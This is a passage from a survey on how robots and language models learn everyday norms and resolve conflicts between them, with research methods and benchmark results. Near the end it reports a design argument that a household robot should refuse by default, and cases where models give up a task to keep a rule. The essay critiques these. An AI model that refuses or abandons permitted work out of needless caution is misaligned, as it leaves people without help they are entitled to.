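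With one supply point, all four methods learned to help whenever the runner needed it, but two of the standard methods never learned to keep away when the runner did not need help. With five points, Guo and colleagues compared their method only with Bayesian IRL, because the others had become too slow. Their method learned to help and rarely got in the way. Bayesian IRL was worse at helping, and because it never caught up with the runner, it did not learn when to help and when to keep away. Both methods succeeded at the party with five guests.

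The experts never had to judge how much more one norm mattered than another, because a guest in need always came first. The experiments therefore show that the network can learn which norm is active, but provide little evidence about whether it can learn the relative importance of active norms. An activation score also doesn't separate whether a norm applies from how much it matters. A low score for privacy could mean that the privacy norm does not apply in the kitchen, or that it applies but something else matters more, and a robot would need to distinguish these cases to explain its actions.

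The method also assumes that the robot's actions do not affect the context, and the robot observes the context without predicting it. In the bedroom, the robot would not consider that the resident will probably wake soon, which is the main reason to wait, or that the vacuum might wake them.

### Norms as penalties

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, start with the example of a driver who breaks the speed limit in an emergency. They represent each norm as a soft constraint, which the robot may break but receives a penalty if it does. The robot already knows the reward for the task, and it looks for the penalties that, when subtracted from that reward, make the demonstrations most likely.

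They model the demonstrator as exponentially less likely to choose a trajectory as its total reward falls. The robot repeatedly compares what the demonstrators do with what it predicts from its current penalties. If it predicts that they will cross blue cells more often than they do, it raises the penalty for blue cells. Unlike INCR's weights, these penalties have a scale. In their grids, a step north lowers the reward by 4 and breaking a constraint lowers it by 50, so a demonstrator should take up to twelve extra steps to keep a constraint.

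The tests used grids of 81 cells, where each action had a 10% chance of failing and producing a random result. The constraints applied to particular cells, colours or directions of movement. With ten sets of 100 demonstrations, the method almost never inferred a constraint that did not exist. When the constraints were absolute prohibitions and actions always had their intended result, it did about as well as or better than an earlier method limited to that case.

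In another test, the robot learned from 50 demonstrations on one grid and then 50 on a new grid, where the colours and forbidden cells were in different places. Over 50 pairs of grids, a robot that kept its earlier penalties learned faster and ended up with more reward than one that started again. A norm about blue cells is useful in any grid that has them, unlike a penalty for one particular cell.

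However, every constraint in these experiments had the same penalty of 50, so they show that the method can find norms but not that it can rank them. Ranking would often be hard with the same amount of data. Suppose a detour round a blue cell takes two extra steps and so costs 8. If the penalty for crossing the cell were only 20, then under the model a demonstrator would cross it about once in 160,000 trips. With a penalty of 50, crossings would be even rarer, so 100 demonstrations would not be enough to distinguish the two penalties.

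Glazier and colleagues count only the constraints a robot invents, not the ones it misses, because the robot cannot discover that a cell is forbidden if no sensible route goes near it.

Penalties learned from easy choices may be too small for harder ones. A penalty of 10 would explain why people take the two-step detour, but a robot that moved to a building where the detour took five extra steps would cross the blue cell. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* finds that learners that include constraints in the reward this way may fail to keep a robot safe in a new environment.

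The robot also has to know how much the demonstrator wants to complete the task, though Glazier and colleagues would like to relax this requirement. If a nurse runs past a "no running" sign to reach a patient and the robot underestimates the urgency, it will conclude that the rule against running hardly matters.

### Readable rules with weights

A written norm is easier to check than the neural network's scores or a table of penalties. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) presents a method that learns readable rules from human trajectories, tested on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and a traffic simulator. These rules are absolute, which is a problem if a later demonstration breaks one. *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) also uses readable rules, but lets the robot break them in exchange for a penalty.

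Their system alternates between two parts. The first, a deep Q-learner, uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action and learns how to reach the goal. The system then looks for actions that the learner would take but the experts never do, such as cutting across the grass. The second part, a program for inductive logic programming, generalises from these examples to a logical rule. The system penalises every action the rule covers, retrains the learner and repeats the process.

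In a simulated road network, the system learned that an action is invalid if it takes the car off the road or into a junction on a red light. Deane and Ray then added demonstrations on a larger, ten-by-ten-square map with a pothole in the road. The experts left the road, drove round the pothole and came back. A car with an absolute rule against leaving the road could not have got past the pothole.

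The system learned a new rule about the pothole and gave it a larger penalty than the rule against leaving the road. Leaving the road still carried a penalty, but the car now did so to get round the pothole and reached its goal. The system did not have to relearn the first rule or restart its training. *Symplex* gives no success rates for this scenario, so the example shows that the idea can work but not how reliably.

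A second paper by the same authors, *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), presents weighted rules as a way to handle norms that may conflict. It reports that the system learned absolute rules faster and more accurately than existing methods in the traffic simulator. Deane's doctoral thesis, *Neurosymbolic learning of constrained behavioural policies through environmental exploration and expert interaction* (2025), adds a test on Pac-Man. In that test, the system followed its learned rules about as well as earlier systems followed rules written by people.

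The system sets penalties by the order in which it learned the rules, so later rules override earlier ones. This works for the pothole example, because people often learn a general rule first and its exceptions later. It works badly when the later rule is less important. A household robot might learn in its first week not to vacuum near sleepers, and in its tenth to put shoes on the rack. It would then penalise leaving shoes off the rack more than vacuuming near sleepers, although nobody in the house had ever treated the shoes as more important. The legal principle that the newer norm prevails has the same weakness. INCR would at least use evidence of what people did when the two norms conflicted.

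A person can correct such mistakes because the rules are readable. In *Symplex*, a user can reject a proposed rule, point the system towards a better one or supply an example that reveals an exception. Someone who knew about potholes could mention them when the system first proposed "stay on the road". Deane's thesis reports a user study in which these tools also helped real users refine the rules.

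### Posing dilemmas

A robot that learns only by watching people has to wait for an informative conflict between norms. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that it could instead make up dilemmas and ask people what they would do. This is easier when the norms are written as explicit formulas, because the robot can search for a situation in which two of them cannot both be true. It could even invent worlds with "bizarre dynamics" to distinguish norms that are always obeyed or broken together in ordinary life.

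In the alarm example, asking could be much faster than watching. Suppose the robot knows that the noise norm weighs between 1 and 64 times as much as the cleaning norm. Leaving discounting aside, it could ask whether someone would put up with a mess for eight minutes to avoid one minute of noise. If the answer is yes, the ratio is above 8, and the robot next asks about 23 minutes. Each answer halves the number of doublings between the bottom and top of the range. After five answers, the top is only about 14% above the bottom. A robot that only watched might need months to see mornings with the right waiting times.

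The number of questions grows slowly with the number of norms. Ten norms have nine independent ratios, so they would need about 45 questions if each ratio started in a similar range. That is a lot to ask one person, but a robot that assigns a probability to each set of weights can choose the questions whose answers it is least sure about. Papadimitriou and colleagues propose using their probabilities in this way. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a related approach, in which a system learns how someone ranks temporal-logic formulas from comparisons between pairs.

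Nobody has shown that answers about invented cases give good weights for real ones. Kasenberg and Scheutz raise the idea as future work but did not test it. A question about eight minutes of mess also describes the mess only by its duration, though the person may care more about whether guests are coming. The stranger the invented world, the less reason there is to expect people to apply their usual priorities in it.

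### What people do and what they endorse

An answer to a dilemma can also reflect a person's norms more accurately than a demonstration. INCR assumes that the demonstrator follows their own norms as well as possible, but people get tired, hurry and forget. Someone who is late for work might vacuum beside a sleeping partner and regret it. From that choice in the original bedroom, INCR would infer that the noise norm weighs less than 10.2 times as much as the cleaning norm. If asked when calm, the same person might say it weighs 20 times as much.

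INCR explains all behaviour by norms, so it cannot represent a person's hurry. If someone leaves a mess because they are exhausted, INCR can only explain it by ranking cleaning below some other norm. Glazier and colleagues' method can attribute part of the behaviour to the person's own goals, if the robot knows how much those goals matter to them.

The right weights depend on what the robot uses them for. To predict whether a resident will vacuum tonight, it should use weights that fit the resident's behaviour. To decide whether to vacuum itself, it should give more weight to what the resident would approve of, since people may object to a robot doing what they do themselves. Olson and Forbus (2021) build this distinction into a system that learns norms from ordinary written language. The system records what people usually do separately from what they think should be done, so it can represent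 a common practice that people disapprove of.

A robot can also learn what people approve of from feedback on its own actions, which demonstrations by people don't provide. In *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), a simulated robot in a grid world learned from both instructions and a teacher's evaluations of its actions. It learned to reach its goal with few norm violations, and it learned faster when teachers could comment on which rooms it may enter instead of on each movement.

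People's answers can also be distorted, because they may describe themselves as more patient than they are or give the answer that sounds best. A resident who says that quiet always comes first might still complain when the robot leaves broken eggs on the floor until noon. Glazier and colleagues suggest using a model of people's trade-offs to draw their attention to decisions they could improve. A robot that estimates these trade-offs separately from behaviour and from answers could do this by asking about a particular case: "You vacuumed on Tuesday while he was asleep. Should I do the same?"

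## What should a robot do when people contradict themselves or each other?

The rules people state go out of date, and people seldom withdraw an old rule before stating a new one. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, give the example of Karli, who tells an AI system, "Do not share my medical records." When she marries, she adds, "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking." After having children, she says, "You must share my health conditions with my children." Read literally, the second and third statements each contradict the first. A human assistant would probably treat them as exceptions, and Olson and colleagues want an AI system to do the same without anyone rewriting the original rule.

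### When one person keeps revising their norms

The system stores each statement's speaker, time, context, behaviour and verdict, as in their 2024 calculus. For the permission about the husband, the context is that Karli has a husband, the behaviour is revealing one of her prescriptions to him, and the verdict is "optional". The entry refers to whoever is Karli's husband, so if she remarried, the permission would apply to her new husband even if she didn't want it to.

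The system uses norms only to allow or block what it is already about to do, so it treats "must" like "may". Karli's third statement lets a robot answer her children's questions about her health, but it doesn't prompt the robot to tell them anything unasked. If the children don't know there is something to ask about, the robot won't carry out her wish.

People don't state a norm for every possible action, so the robot also needs a default. It can treat an action as forbidden unless a stated permission covers it, or as permitted unless a stated prohibition covers it. Olson and colleagues recommend the default-forbidden assumption for sensitive acts, such as sharing personal information, and the default-permitted assumption for simple ones, such as walking or sitting.

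With the default-forbidden assumption, a permission stands unless one of two kinds of prohibition cancels it:

- A later prohibition that covers everything the permission covers cancels the whole permission.
- A prohibition that covers only part of what the permission covers cancels that part, whether it came earlier or later.

The table applies these rules to four pairs of statements.

| Karli's first statement | Her second statement | May the robot tell her husband about her prescriptions? |
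|---|---|---|
| Do not share my medical records | You may tell my husband about my prescriptions | Yes |
| You may tell my husband about my prescriptions | Do not share my medical records | No |
| You may share my medical records | Do not tell my husband about my prescriptions | No |
| Do not tell my husband about my prescriptions | You may share my medical records | No |

In the first two rows, the answer depends on the order. A narrow permission makes an exception to an earlier ban, but a later ban on sharing any records cancels the permission. Cancelling it would be right if Karli had separated from her husband, but wrong if she was only reminding the robot of her general rule, because the reminder would cancel every exception she had made, including the one for her children.

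The order makes no difference in the last two rows. Even if Karli says years later that the robot may share her records, her husband stays excluded until she specifically lifts the ban on him. The rules therefore favour secrecy, since a general ban can cancel an earlier specific permission but a general permission cannot cancel an earlier specific ban. This bias seems right for medical records because Karli cannot reverse a disclosure the way she can a refusal.

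Some norms overlap without either containing the other. If Karli says "You may share my medical records" and "Do not upset my husband", the robot may share the records only when doing so won't upset him. Olson and colleagues assume that the robot already has the background knowledge to tell whether sharing them would upset him.

The default-permitted version appears to have a fault. In *A Formal Theory of Norms*, the doctoral dissertation behind the system, Olson (2025) gives a rule that lets a later, narrower permission cancel a prohibition, but the rule does not check that the requested action falls under that permission. Read literally, the rule would lift Karli's entire ban on sharing her medical records once she let the robot tell her husband about her prescriptions, and the robot could then give all her records to a neighbour who asked. Adding one condition, that the permission must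 cover the requested action, would fix this.

Olson and colleagues prove that the robot never concludes that an action is both permitted and forbidden. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the robot treats an action as forbidden whenever it cannot show that the action is permitted. The robot therefore always reaches a single verdict, though that verdict may differ from what Karli meant.

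### What changed from the 2024 calculus

The calculus that Olson and colleagues published in 2024 has no default, so it gives the robot no verdict on anything the stated norms don't settle. It also treats permissions more cautiously than the 2026 system does. If someone says that cooking is optional, it does not follow in the calculus that cooking vegetables is allowed. In the 2026 system, a permission covers every more specific action until a prohibition excludes one, so "You may share my preferences" lets the robot tell anyone about any of them.

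Olson accepts that this will lead to unwanted conclusions when a speaker has not yet stated every exception, but considers it reasonably safe because the speaker can add more later. That is fair for information such as who likes pizza, but with a diagnosis, the speaker may think of the exception only after the robot has told someone.

The 2024 paper also rejects *lex specialis*, a common way of resolving norm conflicts in which the more specific norm prevails. It calls the principle a "red herring" because the norms that the principle seems to reconcile are already compatible, like the earlier pair about cleaning the bathroom and not using bleach. When two norms do conflict, the later one prevails. If your sister said weeks ago, "Do not help me cook", and now says, "Help me cook these vegetables", you should help with the vegetables.

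Under the 2026 rules, a specific prohibition again overrides a more general permission. Because permissions now extend to specific actions, "You may share my medical records" conflicts with the ban on telling the husband about prescriptions, and the narrower ban prevails even if it was given first.

### The SocialBot test

Olson and colleagues built these rules into SocialBot, a program in Microsoft Teams that learns which foods, drinks and academic topics its users like. When one user asks about another, SocialBot answers only if the other user's norms allow it. It uses the default-forbidden assumption.

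SocialBot gave the correct reply in all 1,536 synthetic test dialogues, which covered direct, indirect and intersecting conflicts. In each dialogue, one user states two preferences and two privacy norms, and a second user then asks about the first user's preferences.

The program follows fixed rules, so any wrong reply would have meant a mistake in the code or in how it translated the sentences. The perfect score is good evidence that there were no such mistakes in these dialogues. But Olson and colleagues decided which replies were correct, so the score doesn't show whether users would agree with those replies.

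One of the dialogues shows how users might disagree with the rules. Plato says that he likes juice and soda, then tells the robot, "Do not share my preferences about drinks with Socrates," and adds, "You may share my preferences about juice." When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct reply under the rules is "I can't say." The ban covers all drinks but applies only to Socrates, while the permission covers only juice but applies to everyone, so the ban prevails where they overlap. Many listeners would instead take Plato's second instruction as an exception for juice. To test whether users agree with the rules, researchers would have to ask people like Plato what they meant. Olson and colleagues are collecting real conversations with SocialBot, which could help with such a test.

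SocialBot's refusals can also reveal information. It replies "I don't know" when it has no relevant information and "Sorry I can't say" when it has some but may not share it. If a medical robot used the same two replies, a relative who asked whether Karli took antidepressants could learn the answer from the refusal.

### Letting the owner decide

SocialBot considers only the norms of the person the information is about. Olson defends this by arguing that a piece of private information has a single owner, but some information concerns several people. If Karli's records mention a hereditary illness, her sister might want to keep it from the rest of the family. Household norms about noise, visitors or alcohol often have no obvious owner.

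One solution is to put the robot's owner in charge. Robohub's *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition* (2021) describes a contest to design the ethics of a simulated robot that fetches things in a home. A single mother who works as a police officer lives there with her teenage daughter, a baby and a dog, and the daughter's college-aged boyfriend also uses the robot. The house contains alcohol, a handgun and confidential work documents. Seven teams attempted the challenge, but only one, made up of four graduate students at the University of Toronto, submitted a full design, called JEEVES.

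JEEVES acts as an extension of the mother and does only what she would accept. If the boyfriend asks for an alcoholic drink, the robot brings it only if the mother requests it herself. It also refuses any delivery that would create a hazard. For example, it will not bring the baby chocolate while the dog is in the room, because chocolate is unsafe for dogs.

The organisers polled 172 people about the design. Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* (2021) reports that about 43% thought it dealt with the ethical challenges effectively. About 60% disliked its assumption that the mother's intentions and choices are always good. One respondent asked what would happen if two parents disagreed. A judge asked what the robot should do if the mother was drunk and made the wrong decision.

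The rule against hazards partly addresses this criticism, since the robot could refuse to give the mother her gun if she was drunk. But the decision would then depend on the robot's own estimate of the danger rather than on the owner's authority, and the danger can be difficult to estimate. Another judge imagined an armed thief breaking in while the daughter needed the gun to defend herself. In that case, withholding the gun might be more dangerous than handing it over.

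A robot can also favour its owner without an explicit rule. If another person interrupts *COMMET* with a command, it uses only its user's past preferences to settle the dispute.

### Ranking people by role

A robot could instead give people authority according to their role. EthioFetch, one of the five entries in Open Roboethics Institute's *Second Roboethics Competition* (2022), checks whether both the person requesting an object and its destination have permission to access it. This handles the alcohol and the work documents without making one person responsible for everything, but someone still has to assign the permissions, and the two parents may disagree about those too.

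*Harness-MU* (2026) presents a system for AI agents that serve several people in an organisation. Each user has a level in a strict hierarchy. The agent looks for the outcome that best satisfies the users, giving more weight to those with more authority and staying within privacy limits.

A single ranking of people works poorly when authority depends on the subject. In a care home, a nurse should outrank a resident on the dose of a drug, but the resident should outrank the nurse on who may enter the bedroom or see family photographs. A designer could write a separate ranking for each subject, but would have to foresee which subjects will come up.

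A clear ranking is useful only if the robot keeps to it. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tested 26 language models with users who had different roles and conflicting aims. The leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable, and they violated privacy more often as the conversations went on.

### Combining everyone's norms

A robot could also try to take everyone's norms into account. Olson suggests estimating what a group believes by treating each member's statements as evidence. SocialBot could then guess a new user's privacy norms from those of the user's group. The guess will be wrong for anyone who is more private than the rest. The group can also agree on something harmful, so Olson lets a few fixed moral norms, such as one against harming others, override the group's beliefs.

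Counting opinions also leaves out people's reasons. Alcaraz points out that if stakeholders judge a situation separately and then vote, one of them may have an argument that would have changed the others' minds. Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, have the robot weigh people's arguments instead. In their example, a robot tests how frail older people are. When a test goes wrong, the caregiver may want to repeat it even though the patient doesn't.

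Each argument has a starting score between 0 and 1, and it can support or attack an option or another argument. For each option, the robot adds up the strengths of the supporting arguments and subtracts those of the attacking ones to get a total E. The options themselves start at 0.5, so an option's final strength is:

0.5 + 0.5 × E² / (1 + E²) if E is positive, and 0.5 − 0.5 × E² / (1 + E²) if it is not

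Suppose the caregiver gives two arguments for repeating the test and the patient, who is short of time, gives one against. All three have a score of 0.5. For repeating, E is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives repeating a strength of 0.6. Not repeating has a strength of 0.4, so the robot decides to repeat. Then the patient loses balance during another test, which adds a 0.6-strength argument against repeating, based on the risk of falling. E for repeating drops to −0.1, and the robot decides against repeating by 0.505 to 0.495.

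People can follow this reasoning, but they can also get their way by listing more arguments. If the caregiver had also selected "The patient may be in poor condition" from the list of possible arguments, the robot would have decided, by about 0.57 to 0.43, to repeat the test despite the risk of a fall. Users may also give their own arguments higher scores. Civit and colleagues suggest adding a safety layer to detect people who manipulate the result.

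An argument's effect also depends on its place in the structure. With every argument active, "Someone is available to monitor for falls" changes the strength of each option by only about 0.01, because it attacks the argument about falling and not an option directly. But in a real clinic, having someone there to catch the patient might be enough to decide between the options.

Civit and colleagues consider giving more weight to a caregiver's arguments about health, but warn that this could bias the robot against the patient's autonomy. A more basic problem is that a patient who refuses a physical test may be exercising a right, which the robot should not override however many arguments favour the test. In the study of nurses described earlier, people did not accept a robot's decision to medicate a patient by force, which suggests that many would object to a robot overriding this refusal too.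 Civit and colleagues worked through the case by calculation and have not yet tried the system in a real-world setting.

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) applies argumentation to a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana. The home must choose between doing nothing, telling the parents, and telling both the parents and the police. Under the family's norms, the parents should handle it, but the manufacturer wants to protect its customers' privacy, and the law requires a report to the police. The teenager argues that the law does not apply to medical use, but the system rejects that argument because the home's sensors indicate that the use is recreational.

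Argumentation has removed a bad argument, leaving two consistent positions, one for calling the police and one against. Liao and colleagues choose between such positions by comparing the values behind them, rather than by majority vote or by always putting the law first. Someone has to supply a ranking of those values. Under one of their two methods of comparison, the position that includes the highest-ranked value always wins when the values form a single order. In their example, legality ranks first and parental responsibility second, so by this method the home calls the police. If responsibility ranked above legality, the home would leave the matter to the parents, which means that whoever ranks the values makes the decision.

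Alcaraz describes a later version of the system that ranks the stakeholders only as a last resort, after comparing their arguments and combining their norms. Alcaraz also warns that stakeholders may say as little as possible because they have to reveal their reasoning to one another. For example, a teenager might not want to explain a medical condition to a system that shows every argument to the parents.

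### Asking the people involved

The robot can also leave the decision to the people who disagree. In one example from Kim and colleagues' LUDIUS benchmark, someone asks the robot for scissors, but another person picks up the only pair just before the robot reaches it. The robot tells the second person that somebody else has asked for the scissors. The two people can then decide who needs them first, which they probably know better than the robot. Civit and colleagues' robot can also ask its users for more input when its options tie.

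Asking works less well when one person's request is private. The robot cannot ask Aria whether to keep Theo's wedding slideshow secret from her without revealing it. Asking also favours whoever is present. If one parent allows the daughter a glass of wine while the other is at work, the robot has an answer but has not resolved the disagreement. If both parents are at home and cannot agree, asking again will only annoy them.

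The robot then needs a default for disputes, just as SocialBot needs one for silence. *Good Things Come in Trees* (2024) sets out an ethical policy for a household robot that fetches objects. It recommends caution because the average user can fetch the object without help, so a refusal is inconvenient but leaves them no worse off than if they had no robot. This argument fails for people who depend on the robot. The care robot's patient cannot get up to fetch the painkiller, so if the family and the supervisor disagree about whether the robot should bring it, a robot that refuses by default sides with the supervisor.

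## Can language models supply the norms and settle the conflicts?

Someone has to give a robot its norms by writing them down, demonstrating them or correcting its mistakes. A language model could save much of this work because it has learned from a large amount of text in which people describe, recommend and complain about everyday behaviour. It can suggest that a robot should knock before entering a bedroom even if nobody in the house has mentioned knocking. It also works with ordinary sentences, so a designer doesn't have to define terms such as *asleep* and *vacuum* first.

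The robot must also recognise which norms apply in the room it is in and decide which should give way when they conflict. Tests suggest that language models have learned many more norms than they apply without a reminder.

### Which mug does the speaker mean?

*Where Norms and References Collide*, by Mitchell Abrams and colleagues, tests whether models can use norms to understand a request. Suppose someone asks a robot for a mug, and there is one clean mug and two with leftover coffee. They probably want the clean mug if they are serving drinks and a dirty one if they are washing up, so the robot needs a norm to work out which they mean.

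Abrams and colleagues wrote 120 scenes of this kind and recruited 210 people online to say which object the speaker meant. Each person read six scenes and could select more than one object. The researchers kept the 51 scenes in which the object they expected got the most votes or tied for the most. A program then generated 9,000 variations, changing details such as the type of object but keeping the properties that mattered, such as "clean" and "dirty".

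The resulting test, called SNIC, has 1,000 scenes in each of nine categories. Seven categories involve a single norm, such as serving with clean kitchen items. The other two involve conflicts between norms, and their expected answers follow the two tidying rules described earlier: hazards come before dirty items, and in a library, dirty items on the floor come before books and other objects.

Twelve models took the test under three conditions. In the first, they received only a description in English. The second added the same facts in a formal notation, with lines such as "property(obj2, clean)", and the third added a list of norms. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models and the average for all twelve.

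| Model | Description only | With formal facts | With formal facts and norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 3B | 33.7 | 12.0 | 26.6 |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 54.0 | 38.7 | 54.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 44.8 | 45.1 | 80.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.6 | 51.4 | 93.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0 | 59.6 | 99.6 |
| Average of all twelve | 45.0 | 43.6 | 70.5 |

The formal facts raised GPT-4.1's score by less than 3 points, and the norms raised it by another 40. Abrams and colleagues conclude that the models contain little information about implicit norms but can apply norms that someone supplies. However, a model might contain the norm that people cook with clean tools and still fail to use it to settle an ambiguous request.

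The human participants had similar trouble. On the 51 selected scenes, half of their responses named only the expected object, and another 34% named it along with others. Eleven of the models answered the same scenes from the description alone and averaged 53%. This comparison is rough because participants could select several objects instead of choosing one, but it gives little reason to think the models understood these requests much worse than people did.

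The evidence about norm conflicts is especially thin. All 2,000 conflict scenes come from eight originals, which received 72 human responses. People named only the expected object in 37.0% of responses to the scenes with a hazard and 31.1% of responses to the library scenes. The researchers had selected these scenes because the expected object did well in them.

The study also measures agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was slightly below zero in both conflict categories. This is weak evidence of disagreement, because kappa can be near zero even when most people choose the expected object, if they choose it about equally often in every scene. The category with the highest share of exact matches, 64.7%, had a kappa of −0.11. The low percentages are a better reason than kappa to doubt that the conflict scenes have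 one right answer.

The list of norms also affects what the third condition can show, because it includes the two tidying rules, which resolve the two conflicts. If the models received the whole list, they only had to apply a resolution the researchers had already chosen.

GPT-4.1 could do this very reliably. It made about 36 errors in 9,000 scenes, so even if every error was in a conflict scene, it got more than 98% of the conflict scenes right. A household that can state its priorities clearly could therefore expect a capable model to apply them in simple cases. The result doesn't show that the model could work out a priority for itself. Its score of 57% without the norms doesn't show this either, because it could have reached that score without resolving any conflict correctly.

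### Recognising that a norm applies

SNIC describes every relevant fact in words, but a robot has to find those facts in what its cameras show. *NormAct* tests this with 550 simulated scenes. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each received an image from the robot's viewpoint, an ordinary goal and a list of possible actions, then planned what the robot should do. In every scene, the robot could reach its goal whether it followed or broke an unstated norm.

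The models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. Naming the general kind of norm, such as traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the rule itself raised it to 63.8%. When the task was to return a shared object or wash a used dish, the models never followed the norm without a hint.

Further tests with Gemini 3 Pro help explain these failures. The table shows how its results changed with different kinds of help.

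| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Kept the norm | Kept the norm and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms from a large database | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A suggestion from NormPredictor, a small model trained to spot norms in images | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| A written description of the relevant people, objects and positions | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The rule itself | 70.4% | 59.6% |

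The written description mentions no norm, yet it improved compliance almost as much as the rule did. Most of these norms must therefore have been in Gemini 3 Pro already, and the model failed to connect them with the picture. But people wrote the descriptions and chose which facts to include. A robot would have to pick out those facts itself, and the model had the most difficulty with this step.

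Searching the database of 150,000 norms barely helped. Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *EgoNormia*, had more success by retrieving examples from similar situations. Their test has 1,853 questions about videos filmed from a person's viewpoint, and a model must choose both the best next action and the best reason for it. Five relevant examples raised GPT-4o's score from 39.8% to 49.2%, while random examples raised it only to 41.3%. On 11 questions about video from a robot's viewpoint, retrieval increased the number of correct answers from one to five, compared with eight for people.

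A robot also has to judge when it has seen enough to act. In *AIRIS*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 45 models on first-person videos of social encounters, showing them only the footage up to each question. The best model scored 93.6% on questions about whom to attend to and what that person was looking at, pointing to or feeling. But every model scored below 14.7% on choosing a complete reaction.

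That second figure is low partly because the scoring is strict. A complete reaction can involve four choices: whether to engage, what kind of action to take, which particular action, and the purpose of anything the robot says. A model that got each choice right 60% of the time, independently of the others, would get all four right only 13% of the time.

Guessing too early could cause more trouble for a robot that looks for norm conflicts. Zhou and colleagues found that when a video did not yet show enough to tell what a person wanted, models still guessed in 26% to 51% of cases, depending on the model family. A robot that did this might see a conflict between a household rule and a request nobody had made.

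### Choosing between norms

Many of the *EgoNormia* videos show conflicting norms. In one, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and the norm of helping conflicts with the norm of keeping a safe distance. Across the whole test, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both the action and the reason right on 53.7% of the questions, while people did so on 92.4%.

Rezaei and colleagues classified the errors that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and people made on 100 of the questions. Most of the models' errors came from misjudging what was sensible in the situation, and fewer than a quarter came from misreading the video. Errors in ranking norms made up a larger share for Gemini 2.5 Flash than for the weaker GPT-4o, and the largest share for people, who made the fewest errors overall. The researchers suggest that more capable models struggle more with priorities, but the share can grow simply because a better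 model makes fewer errors of other kinds.

*NormAct* provides clearer evidence that models make unnecessary trade-offs between goals and norms. Every scene had a solution that satisfied both, but without guidance the models sacrificed one for the other in 6.8% of trials. When they received the specific rule, this rose to 21.9%, although they made fewer errors overall. A robot with this weakness might obey a rule against entering a private room by abandoning its errand, when it could have knocked and asked.

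SNIC's results come from models released in 2024 and 2025. These are no longer the strongest, so the results probably understate what current models can do. Kim and colleagues ran older and newer models through the same LUDIUS episodes, and GPT-4o succeeded in 24.3% of them, compared with 83.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Some of GPT-4o's failures had little to do with social judgment, because it often wrote a reply without using the command that makes the robot speak. But it also aimed at the right response less often, for example 40% of the time in episodes built around several people, compared with 90% for GPT-6 Astra.

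Current models are fairly good at following rules that a household has stated. In one set of 100 LUDIUS episodes, a family celebrates Korean Lunar New Year and the robot receives the family's rules in advance. Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 had the highest success rate, 87%. The researchers also reversed the rules in 11 episodes, for example by having the robot serve children before elders. Seven models had passed these episodes 57 times under the original rules, and in 56 of those cases the model also passed under the reversed rules. An owner can therefore correct a model's general assumptions by telling it what the household does.

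The robot also has to find a way to do the task within the rules. In one example from the benchmark, a household doesn't allow speakers to be used after 10 p.m., and a resident asks for the news at 11:10. The robot should turn on the television with captions and no sound. Refusing counts as a failure, even though it keeps the rule.

The models had more trouble when two people wanted incompatible things. For example, Margaret asks the robot to leave an open notebook where it is, and then Arthur asks the robot to bring it to him. The robot should leave the notebook in place, explain why, and suggest an alternative, such as Arthur reading it there. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 77% of the episodes involving several people, while the other leading 2026 models succeeded in 62% to 71%. GPT-6 Astra aimed for the right response in 90% of these episodes, so some of its failures came from carrying out a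 good decision badly.

These homes are simulated and language models play the residents, so a real robot could do better or worse. Overall scores can also hide weaknesses that matter in a particular home. *RobotEQ* (2026), another benchmark for robots, labels 1,442 of its cases as tests of sensitivity to people's feelings but only 325 as tests of privacy, so a model could score well overall and still be poor at protecting privacy.

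### Combining a language model with explicit rules

A robot could use a language model to suggest norms and a separate program to apply them. One reason is that language models can reason inconsistently about obligation. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests models on pairs of logically equivalent inferences, such as "if something is obligatory, it is permitted" and "if something is not permitted, it is not obligatory". Models often judge the two forms differently, whereas a program with fixed rules would treat them alike.

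The program still needs rules that can handle conflicts. The benchmark counts both forms of this inference as valid, but they amount to the principle of standard deontic logic, described earlier, that makes norm conflicts impossible. A program for the care robot would have to omit that principle.

Zhang et al. combine a language model with evidence checks and a fixed order of priorities. Their system checks whether an instruction makes sense before the robot acts on it:

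1. GPT-4 Turbo lists what the instruction takes for granted, suggests what might be wrong with it and says what evidence would settle the matter.
2. The robot gathers that evidence from its sensors, connected devices and records of permissions or household rules.
3. The language model discards any suspected problem that the evidence does not support.
4. If several problems remain, the system selects the main one in a fixed order: safety first, then norms and ethics, then coordination between people, then efficiency.
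5. The robot responds according to the type of problem. It might ask for permission if the instruction breaks a norm, or propose a compromise if people disagree. If the problem is severe, it refuses and offers a safer alternative.

For example, if someone tells the robot to put out a fire with water, the language model triggers a check for live electricity nearby. If there is any, the robot refuses and suggests another way to put out the fire.

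The evaluation used ten everyday scenes with five trials each. Three people decided the right response for each trial without seeing the system's output. The system identified the right type of problem in 88% of trials and chose the right response in 84%. The language model alone scored 46% and 44%. When the system could suggest problems but not revise them based on evidence, it identified the right type in 64% of trials.

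Disagreements between people were again the hardest cases. In one scene, a parent wants the television off but a child wants it on. In another, a doctor wants to continue a treatment but the patient wants to stop. The system gave the expected response in three of five trials in each of these scenes, and in 38 of 40 trials across the other eight scenes. There were few trials, but the findings fit the LUDIUS results.

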